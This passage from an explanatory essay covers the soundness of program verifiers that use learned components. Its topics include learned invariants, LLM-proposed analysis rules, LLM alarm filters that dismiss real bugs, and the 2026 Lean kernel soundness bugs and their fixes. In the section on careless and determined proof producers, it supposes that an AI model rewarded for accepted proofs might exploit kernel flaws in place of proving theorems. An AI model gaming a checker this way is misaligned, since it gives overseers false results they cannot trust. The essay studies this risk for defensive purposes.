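If all three hold, the tool never wrongly answers "safe". Whenever it answers "safe", the checker has accepted a certificate, so the checked statement is true, and that statement is what the user wanted to know. The argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. A network whose guesses are wrong 99% of the time makes the tool slow, and one that is always wrong makes it useless, but neither can cause a wrong "safe" answer.

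The second premise fails when a network labels programs directly, because nothing checks its labels. It also failed for the "terminates" answers in the halting study, which came without evidence. The third premise can fail in IRIS, because its analyser checks only the dangerous operations that a language model has listed, while the user wants to know about all of them. It also fails when an extracted algorithm is proved correct but the tool keeps running the original network, because the proof doesn't cover that network.

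Using a language model as the checker violates the first premise. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models treat evidence from an analyser. They gave models pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, with notes about what the code guarantees. Some notes were false, stating either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

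False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly, apparently because they made the models look for the check and find it. This is a problem for a safety tool because the models were most easily misled by claims that code was safe. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. Having the model verify each note in a separate step raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

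Conventional proof checkers have had bugs too, so the first premise needs support even when no language model does the checking. The third premise also needs support, because formal statements don't always mean what their authors intended.

### An invariant for a simple loop

A loop invariant is a statement that holds every time a program reaches the top of a loop. It can serve as a certificate for a loop that runs any number of times. This program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

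```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

The specification says that 2s = n(n + 1) when the loop ends, for every whole number n ≥ 0. Suppose a network proposes the invariant 2s = i(i + 1). The checker has to confirm three things:

1. The invariant holds at the start. Both i and s are 0, and 2 × 0 = 0 × 1.
2. Each pass preserves it. If 2s = i(i + 1) before a pass, the new i is i + 1 and the new s is s + i + 1. Twice the new s is i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2), which is what the invariant requires for the new i.
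3. The invariant gives the result at the exit. The loop stops when i ≥ n, so the checker has to show that 2s = i(i + 1) and i ≥ n together imply 2s = n(n + 1).

The third check fails. With n = 3, i = 5 and s = 15, the invariant holds and the loop would stop, but 2s is 30 and n(n + 1) is 12. The program never reaches this state, but the proposed invariant does not rule it out. The checker therefore rejects the certificate, even though the program is correct and the invariant is true.

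The counterexample shows what is missing, and the network can then propose "2s = i(i + 1) and i ≤ n". The added condition, i ≤ n, holds at the start because n is at least 0. Each pass preserves it because the body runs only when i < n, so i + 1 is at most n. At the exit, i ≥ n and i ≤ n give i = n, so 2s = n(n + 1). All three checks now succeed, which proves the result for every n.

A false guess fails earlier. For example, 2s = i(i − 1) holds at the start, but after one pass both i and s are 1, so the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.

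These checks show that the answer is right if the loop ends. A ranking function can show that it does end. Such a function decreases by at least 1 on every pass and can't fall below some fixed limit while the loop is running. Here n − i works, because it falls by 1 each time and is positive whenever the body runs. A network might instead propose n − s, which also falls on every pass. The checker would reject it because s grows much faster than i, so no fixed lower limit works for every n.

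The proof treats the variables as ordinary integers. If s is an unsigned 32-bit number, it first wraps around when n is 92,682 and no longer equals the sum. The three checks would still be valid, but for a different program from the one that runs.

### Where a learned component can go

The effect of a mistake depends on where the learned component sits in the tool.

| What the learned component does | What a mistake can cause | Premise it can break |
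|---|---|---|
| Chooses which proof step to try next | A slower search, or no proof in the available time | None |
| Proposes an invariant, a ranking function or a whole proof | A rejected certificate | None |
| Proposes an analysis rule that a solver must prove sound | A rejected rule | None |
| Chooses among analysis results that are all sound | More false alarms | None |
| Chooses which code or inputs an analyser examines | A missed error | The checked statement is the intended one |
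| Removes alarms after the analysis | A missed error | Nothing bypasses the checker |
| Decides whether the evidence is good enough | A missed error | The checker is sound |

Learned invariants were among the first successes. In 2020, Gabriel Ryan and colleagues trained small networks on values recorded while loops ran, turned each network into a formula and checked it with the solver Z3. Their tool, CLN2INV, solved all 124 solvable problems in a standard collection, averaging about a second each. A later tool, Lemur, uses a language model to propose invariants and conventional verifiers to check them. It proved some competition programs that the verifiers could not prove alone within the time limit.

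In 2022, Mirco Giacobbe, Daniel Kroening and Julian Parsert used a neural network as a ranking function to prove that programs terminate. They trained it on recorded runs so that its output fell with each pass, then used a solver to prove that the output falls on every possible pass and stays above a limit. The method worked on some programs with nonlinear expressions that leading tools couldn't handle. Nobody has to interpret the network, because the solver checks the only two properties that matter. General language models are less dependable sources of certificates. In the halting study, only about 41% of the best models' correct "does not terminate" answers came with a valid witness.

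### Rules that a solver has to accept

An unsound analysis rule can do more damage than a wrong invariant because the analyser may apply it to every program. *Nice to Meet You* (2025) reports that unsound rules have caused LLVM and GCC, two widely used compiler systems, to produce incorrect code. The paper presents a program that searches for new rules for integer operations, combines simpler rules into more precise ones, and proves every result sound. LLVM's own rules are less precise than 17% of the new ones.

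*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to propose the rules. Its analyser proves limits on the outputs of neural networks, so it needs a rule for each kind of function inside a network. For example, the function HardSigmoid is 0 for inputs up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. Given a range of inputs, the rule must supply a lower and an upper limit on the output. It must also supply two straight lines, one that never goes above the function over that range and one that never goes below it.

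In one proposed rule, the formula for the upper line contained an extra factor. The solver found a counterexample with inputs between −4 and 2. At 3/2, the function equals 3/4, but the line that should have been above it was at −5/18. Without the extra factor, the line would have been at 55/72, just above the function. If an analyser had used the faulty rule, it could have excluded values that the network produces. Instead, the language model received the counterexample and a score for how badly the rule had failed, and proposed a new rule.

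GPT-5 found a sound rule for HardSigmoid without any counterexamples, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed much more feedback. Once the solver had proved a rule, it didn't matter which model proposed it or how many attempts it took.

The solver couldn't handle GELU, ELU or the ordinary sigmoid function, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly states that the function always rises, so that its values at the two ends of a range are its lowest and highest values there. GELU falls before it rises, from about −0.004 at −3 to about −0.17 at −0.75, then back up to 0 at 0. For inputs between −3 and 0, the rule as described gives a lowest value of about −0.004, when the function goes down to about −0.17.

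With the GELU rule, the analyser certified up to 100% of the test images that a network had classified correctly. Certifying an image means concluding that no small change to it would alter the network's answer. This result doesn't show that the rule is good, since an unsound rule can make false claims easier to certify. The mistake was in a rule that had bypassed the solver, which the second premise forbids.

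Another approach is to search only among sound results. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, describe a family of sound results for each program step, then adjust numerical settings to find a precise one. In one example, an existing analyser concludes that x ≤ 9 after a subtraction, although the same facts imply x ≤ −1. Both conclusions are true, but only x ≤ −1 proves the required x ≤ 0. Their method uses mathematical optimisation rather than a trained network. A network could choose the settings just as safely, since a bad choice would only make the analysis less precise.

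### Removing alarms after the analysis

Many developers use language models to dismiss false alarms from a conventional analyser, as LuaTaint does. If the model can delete reports without proof, the combined tool is no longer sound, even though the analyser still examines all the code.

Deleting an alarm is a stronger claim than confirming one, because a single run that triggers the error confirms the alarm, while deleting it implies that no run does. *REPOAUDIT* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a bug finder that uses a language model to follow values through a program and a validator to remove doubtful reports. It found 40 real bugs in 15 projects, and 78% of its reports were right. That makes it useful, but the lack of a report is not evidence that code is safe.

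In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, Li and Pei (2025) measured how many real bugs language models dismiss. They used warnings about Android device drivers from the analyser Suture. About 90% of Suture's warnings are false. With a simple prompt, they showed the model the code and asked whether the warning was genuine. In their structured method, BugLens, the model first ignored any checks in the code and considered what could go wrong if an attacker had complete control of the suspicious value. If that could do serious harm, the model then traced the checks on the value and worked out whether a run of the program could get past them.

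The test had 120 warnings, of which 22 were real bugs.

| Model | Real bugs dismissed, simple prompt | Real bugs dismissed, BugLens | False alarms kept, simple prompt | False alarms kept, BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| o1 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 4 | 42 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 12 | 24 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 13 | 51 | 2 |

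BugLens helped o3-mini a great deal, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dismiss many more real bugs. Claude's F1 score still rose from 0.44 to 0.54, because the drop in false alarms outweighed the increase in missed bugs. A team choosing its filter by F1 score would have switched to the version that dismissed more real bugs.

o3-mini's result of zero missed bugs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Individual runs dismissed real bugs, and majority voting corrected those errors. Li and Pei designed part of the method in response to mistakes they had seen, so the result may be worse on new code. Even if the 22 bugs were independent and representative, missing none of them would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to 13%.

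People also dismiss real bugs by mistake. Reviewers in an earlier study had dismissed four of the 24 real bugs in the full set of Suture warnings, but BugLens kept all four.

Filters are popular because false alarms take up so much time. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, of which 328 were false. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to review each alarm. A method that combined a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. None of the methods that used language models cost more than 12 cents per alarm.

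At those rates, the best filter would save 51 to 107 hours of work on this set. If, for illustration, it also dismissed five of the 105 real bugs, developers would save about 10 to 21 hours for each bug missed. That could be worthwhile if the bug briefly stops an advertisement from loading, but not if it affects a car's brakes.

### Giving the decision back to an analyser

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same research group, uses the language model differently. It starts from a driver bug that both a language model and human reviewers had overlooked. The driver rejects any value above 16, then uses the value to limit a loop that writes to a 16-element array. This check is insufficient because the value is a signed 64-bit number and the loop uses a 32-bit copy. An attacker can supply −4,294,967,279, which passes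 the check because it is negative. Its lowest 32 bits represent 17, so the loop writes one element past the end of the array.

Their tool, EVIDENT, uses Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyser based on abstract interpretation, rather than the model to check whether this can happen. The model writes a small C program, called a harness, that sets up the relevant part of the driver, and Eva analyses it. Analysing the whole kernel this precisely would take too long, but a harness is small enough. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if Eva proves that the error can't occur in the harness.

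This differs slightly from checking a certificate because Eva proves a statement about the harness, while the user wants to know about the driver. If the model restricts the input to values between 0 and 16, Eva can correctly prove the harness safe while the bug remains in the driver. EVIDENT therefore requires numerical inputs to cover the full range of their types. It also checks that the harness doesn't narrow those ranges before the driver code starts, that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and that it doesn't skip earlier steps on the reported path. These checks catch common mistakes, but they don't prove that the harness includes every dangerous run.

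Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with BugLens and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 200 warnings that included 40 real bugs. They switched off the part of BugLens that rates how much harm an error could do, so that all the methods performed the same task. The results below are for GPT-5.5.

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
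| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

EVIDENT had the lowest accuracy and was the only method that dismissed no real bugs. It also dismissed none with three other models, while BugLens dismissed 4 to 17, depending on the model. The problem that the 2025 study found therefore persisted with newer models.

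In a variation of EVIDENT where the model could choose the input ranges and nothing checked the harness, the tool removed 116 false alarms but also dismissed nine real bugs, eight of them because the ranges were too narrow. Requiring full ranges reduced the number of dismissed bugs to one, and adding the harness checks reduced it to zero. In another variation, the model received Eva's results for the checked harnesses and made the final decision itself. It dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it reasoned wrongly about C integers, and removed four fewer false alarms than Eva had.

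Missing none of the 40 bugs is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that no bug will be missed. Li and colleagues developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, using harnesses from a different model, and 39 of the 40 bugs came from two groups of drivers. Even if the 40 bugs were independent, zero misses would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 7%. A guarantee would require proving that every dangerous run of the driver has a counterpart in the harness, which could be as hard as analysing the driver itself.

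### What if the tool often gives no answer?

A sound tool that often fails to find a proof may not make people safer. If developers have to review too many warnings, they may ignore the tool or ask a language model for a quick verdict. Liu and Gao cite research showing that false alarms are a main reason developers avoid static analysers.

EVIDENT left 98 of the 200 warnings for people to review, including all 40 real bugs. If developers passed those 98 to BugLens and it made the same decisions as before, it would dismiss 14 real bugs, as many as if EVIDENT had never run. EVIDENT's guarantee covers only the warnings it dismisses, so it can't prevent an unreliable filter from dismissing real bugs among the rest.

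Careful review may be more manageable than it seems, though. BugLens left 59 warnings, and EVIDENT's users would have to review 39 more than that. At Tencent's rate of 10 to 20 minutes per warning, they would spend an extra 6.5 to 13 hours to keep 14 real bugs, or between 28 and 56 minutes per bug. Driver warnings may take longer to review than alarms in advertising software, but a bug that lets an attacker corrupt a phone's memory is probably worth several hours of review.

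Developers can also make a missing proof less of a problem. In the earlier example of 100/(x\*x + 7), they could add a test that stops the program before the division if the divisor is zero, which makes the program easier for the analyser to prove safe. This doesn't work everywhere, since stopping may be dangerous in an aircraft or a pacemaker.

Better models should also leave fewer cases unanswered. With the small model GPT-5.4 mini, EVIDENT removed 78 false alarms and couldn't finish analyzing 47 warnings. With GPT-5.5, it removed 102 and couldn't finish analyzing one. If a tool meets all three premises, its developers can switch to a better model without repeating tests of how often the model is wrong, because the same checker will check the new model's output.

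The objection is strongest when people need an answer immediately and have no safe alternative. Under the break-even rule from earlier, an unchecked answer may then be better than none if it is accurate enough. But both options carry risk, and having a checker doesn't make an unchecked answer any more reliable.

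## How far the checker itself can be trusted

A checker protects users from a bad network only if the checker itself works. In 2026, people using AI models found several ways to make Lean and Rocq accept false statements.

A tool's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted result to be true. In a proof assistant, it has at least five layers.

| Layer | What it does | What a fault can cause |
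|---|---|---|
| Logic | Sets the rules of proof | A contradiction that follows from the rules themselves |
| Kernel | Checks each proof against the rules | Acceptance of a step that the rules forbid |
| Compiler | Turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions | A correct kernel that runs incorrectly |
| Runtime and libraries | Manage memory and large numbers while the kernel runs | A proof or a number that changes during the check |
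| Hardware | Carries out the instructions | The same, from a failing memory chip for example |

Tactics and networks that propose proofs are outside the trusted base.

### Lean's logic

Lean uses a type theory, in which every expression has a type and a proof of a claim is an expression whose type is that claim. Most mathematicians instead take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as their foundation. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales, who led the project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, finds "some reassurance" about Lean's logic in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate ZFC into a type theory like Lean's, and such a theory back into ZFC with some extra axioms. On this assessment, someone who trusts set theory has little reason to distrust Lean's rules.

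The extra axioms state that there are inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many such cardinals, meaning that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other.

Equiconsistent systems can still prove different things. If ZFC is consistent, it remains so when the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is added. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) therefore proved that Lean's logic and the extended set theory have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The result covers claims such as "this program halts on every input".

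These results are about the rules on paper. The bugs of 2026 were in the software that applies them.

### Careless mistakes and determined searches

A careless proof producer, such as a hurried student or a weak language model, makes mistakes unrelated to the kernel's bugs. It skips a case or cites a lemma that doesn't apply, and the kernel rejects the proof. It could get a false statement accepted only by hitting a bug by accident, which should be rare because most of the bugs described below required very strange inputs.

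Other producers keep searching until the kernel accepts something. An attacker might do this on purpose, and an AI model rewarded for every accepted proof might do it without anyone intending it, because exploiting a bug can be easier than proving a hard theorem. If each attempt has an independent chance q of hitting a flaw, the probability that at least one of N attempts does so is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q were one in a million, for example, this probability would be 0.1% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after a million.

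Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean that year, but that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

### The chance that an accepted statement is true

Suppose a statement is true with probability p before anyone tries to prove it. If it is true, the producer finds a real proof with probability r. If it is false, the producer hits a flaw and gets a false proof accepted with probability f. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an accepted statement is true is

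pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

With the invented values p = 0.5, r = 0.01 and f = 0.001, the result is 0.005/0.0055, or about 91%. One accepted statement in 11 is therefore false, even though the checker wrongly accepts only one false statement in 1,000. The share is this high because real proofs are also rare (r = 0.01).

If a second checker must also accept the proof, and it too fails one time in 1,000, independently of the first, then f falls to one in a million and the probability that an accepted statement is true rises to 99.99%.

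How far an accepted proof can be trusted depends on how r compares with f. For a famous open problem, r might be only one in 10,000. A proof accepted by one checker would then have only a 9% chance of being genuine, and a bug would be the most likely reason it was accepted. If two independent checkers accepted it, the chance would rise to 99%.

More searching increases both r and f. If a producer can get any statement accepted, true or false, then r = f = 1 and the formula gives p, so the checker's acceptance is no evidence that the statement is true.

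### The bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving "False", a statement that can never hold. Every other statement follows from False, so a proof of it can be used to "prove" any theorem.

In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. By July, newer models were helping people find bugs in Lean as well.

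Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A definition should not contain a variable that nothing in the definition introduces. The kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. The fix added the missing check. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. Users who exported the finished proof and checked it separately were safe.

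Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number n eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace it with 3n + 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel by Chris Bailey.

The missing check involved nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its values, and it is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates a nested type into simpler ones before checking it. If a type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the translation dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression in that position. An invalid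 expression there could lead to a proof of False.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's usual front end would have caught the invalid expression, but a program can bypass the front end and send a definition directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it. The kernel now checks the dropped parameters too. Unlike Hulin's bug, this one also worked on exported proofs, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warned.

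Some people proposed restricting the programs that users can run inside Lean, so that nobody could send an invalid definition to the kernel. De Moura rejects this idea because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory. He argues that the kernel has to reject invalid definitions by itself, in its own process.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers use an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to search for more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists 12 changes to the kernel, including the two fixes from July. Five of the changes fixed definite soundness bugs, and one fixed a possible soundness bug. Only two of the five definite bugs could affect a separate check of an exported proof. Most of the other changes were extra precautions.

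The search continued, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes faults in several layers of the trusted base.

| Layer | Fault | Fix | Effect on other kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A failed test for propositions counted as "no" | Stop with an error | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| Kernel | Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Store each answer separately | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
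| Runtime | A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Prevent the corruption | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were safe |
| Arithmetic library | Old versions could make mistakes in rare cases | Require a newer version and limit the size of numbers | Kernels that don't use the library were safe |

The test for propositions decides whether an expression is a claim or ordinary data. Lean restricts what a user can extract from a proof, so the kernel has to identify proofs. If the test couldn't fully determine an expression's type, it returned "not a proposition", and the kernel skipped the restriction. The kernel was essentially treating unknown cases as safe, which a sound analyser can't do. The developers had to fix the error twice because another part of the kernel contained its own copy of the faulty test.

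The equality fault arose because the kernel, to save time, grouped together everything it had found to be equal. Its equality test is sound but incomplete, so it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. With the grouping, the kernel would confirm that a equals c if it had already checked the other two equalities, but not if it checked that one first. The equality was true, but a carefully designed input could use the change in result to make two parts of a definition disagree, which led to a proof of False.

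The overflow is a real case of the wrap-around problem from the earlier division example. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory once none remain. If the 32-bit count overflowed, the runtime could reuse memory that the kernel was still using. Triggering this took at least 18 GB of free memory, so ordinary proofs would hardly ever do it by accident.

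The next fault was outside the kernel. In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean's function for extracting part of a text has a logical definition, which proofs use, and a compiled version, which runs faster. For an extremely large starting position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean lets users prove a claim by running compiled code, so they could prove that the same result was both empty and not empty.

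A proof that relies on compiled code depends on an extra axiom, which appears when the user asks Lean to list the theorem's axioms. Anyone who looked at that list would have seen that this "proof" relied on the compiler as well as the kernel. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and made the compiled version agree with the definition within five days.

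### Do different kernels fail independently?

The 99.99% in the earlier calculation depends on the assumption that the two checkers fail independently. Let s be the probability that the second checker accepts a false proof that has already fooled the first. With the same invented values as before, f is 0.001 × s.

| s | Chance that both accept a false statement | Chance that an accepted statement is true |
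|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 100% (same flaw) | 1 in 1,000 | 90.9% |

The Collatz bug shows how s can reach 100%. Carneiro wrote lean4lean, a kernel in Lean, and is working on a proof that it is correct. He ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so it had the same bug. The proof didn't cover inductive types yet, and de Moura writes that an attempt to finish that part would have exposed the bug.

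nanoda didn't have this bug, but the outdated version had an unrelated one. It didn't check the name of the type in a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported the problem, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean. The invalid expression in the Collatz proof was one that the official kernel never looked at and the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs came to light at the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

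An attacker who knows one bug in each kernel may be able to use both in a single proof, even if the bugs are unrelated. The risk from attackers therefore depends on how often both kernels have an exploitable bug at the same time, rather than on the chance of two accidents coinciding. In an invented example, if each kernel had such a bug 10% of the time, independently of the other, both would have one 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as one in a million. Users can reduce this risk by keeping every kernel up to date. The current version of nanoda, for example, would have rejected the Collatz proof.

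The faulty test for propositions is a harder case because nanoda accepted that false proof too, even though different people had written the two kernels in different languages (C++ and Rust). The developers believe that lean4lean didn't have this fault, although it had shared the Collatz bug. Which kernels fail together therefore varies from bug to bug, and it is hard to know in advance which combination is safest.

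Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't start either. He writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

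He wrote this on July 30, and the record looked better within weeks. nanoda caught all the further mistakes Selsam found in the first round, and it rejected both false proofs based on the equality fault. These were deliberate demonstrations, though, not false theorems that someone had believed. Independent kernels have caught many of the known bugs, but the Collatz proof and the faulty test for propositions show that one extra kernel isn't always enough.

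Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few simple axioms and derive inductive types and recursive functions from them. A mistake in such a derivation can't produce a contradiction, because the small kernel checks every step. Lean and Rocq build these features into the kernel, and Paulson traces several of Rocq's soundness bugs to this choice. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle (a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof) to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

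Breitner's work supports part of this argument by showing that much of what Lean's kernel takes as given can be derived, even in Lean. In August he released a tool that rebuilds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the result follows the expected rules. It caught both of the false proofs based on the equality fault. Switching to another system would still be hard, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has nearly 300,000 theorems, and projects that build on it can't easily move.

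### Kernels with a proof of consistency

In October, the Lean developers responded to the bugs by shipping four more kernels with Lean. Users can now recheck a proof with all four and with a variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron.

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where every type stands for a set and every expression of that type stands for a member of that set. False stands for the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False.

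In an earlier attempt in July, Breitner had asked Claude for a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. This checker wouldn't need a general proof, because each proof it accepted would come with its own justification. It could process a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, partly because it had to repeat many checks just to build the justifications. Con-leche avoids this extra work because its proof covers every input in advance. It executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads.

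The consistency proof covers con-leche's source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still cause a wrong answer. To address this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm, meaning that it behaves as the algorithm allows. Compiler or runtime bugs could then make both kernels accept a wrong proof only if Lean and Rust shared a bug, or if the same proof triggered a separate bug in each. De Moura considers a shared bug very unlikely. The Collatz proof is a reason to take two separate bugs seriously as well, although finding one in each compiler or runtime is probably harder.

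### What the consistency proof assumes

The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency. Lean can therefore prove con-leche consistent only by assuming something beyond its own axioms. The proof also relies on correct formal definitions of what it means for con-leche to accept something and for the result to have a model.

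The official kernel checks the proof that con-leche is consistent. This may seem circular, because if the kernel can accept false proofs, it could accept a false proof of consistency.

This is less serious than it would be if the official kernel had to be perfect, because the kernel only has to be right about one proof, con-leche's consistency proof. Con-leche would be unsafe only if it had a soundness bug and its consistency proof exploited a flaw in the official kernel to pass. Most of the known flaws required definitions that a proof written in good faith would never contain. An attacker who later submits a false theorem can choose that theorem's proof freely, but can't change the consistency proof, which is already public. People can examine it for as long as they like and check it with other kernels.

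This argument could fail in two ways. First, Claude wrote the proof, and a model that searches until the kernel accepts something might exploit a flaw in the kernel. Breitner's supervision and checks with other kernels reduce this risk. Second, Lean's logic could contain a contradiction. Lean could then prove anything, including the consistency of a faulty kernel, and every kernel that correctly followed the rules would accept the proof. No check inside Lean can rule this out. The evidence against it comes from the work of Werner and Carneiro and from decades of experience with set theory.

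De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to finish within months, which would give Lean a third verified kernel. Lean4lean's code follows the official kernel closely, so trying to prove it correct may expose mistakes that the official kernel shares.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that by that evening the official kernel had rechecked all 175,187 modules without rejecting any. The kernels nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean had also accepted the proof, and nanoda took less than 28 minutes.

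The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) added con-ron and several checkers by other developers to the list, and declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof, which makes a hardware error implausible, since the same error would have had to occur on many machines.

Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault that Trail of Bits found. But the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that exploited the fault as Trail of Bits did would show an additional axiom.

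Such thorough checking takes computing resources that many users don't have. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

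De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines, about 400 times the size of Mathlib. At the speed con-leche reaches on Mathlib, one complete check of such a library would take about 11 hours. De Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels won't work at this size, and that these kernels will need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed. Until those exist, users of the largest libraries may have to rely on the official kernel alone for most of their everyday work.

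## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

A kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check whether that statement is the one the user intended, because it has only the statement and the proof. Adding more kernels doesn't help, since they all check the proof against the same statement.

Someone therefore has to translate the user's meaning into a formal language. In autoformalization, an AI model does this translation. This makes formal statements easy to produce, but people still have to read them to know what they mean.

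### How much there is to read

To illustrate the problem, Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The first line imports Mathlib, and the second defines the theorem as the claim that a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The code compiles because Lean only checks that the definition is well formed. But the claim is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers.

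Anyone who knows Lean can spot this mistake in two lines, but many statements are much longer. Someone has proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a Google DeepMind collection. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define all the concepts the conjecture uses.

The company Axiom Math has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the finite groups that can't be broken down into smaller ones. They form several infinite families, plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The file with Axiom's statement of the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, so a reader checking what it means can skip the rest. But as of November 2026, Buzzard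 had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

### When a proof is evidence for its statement

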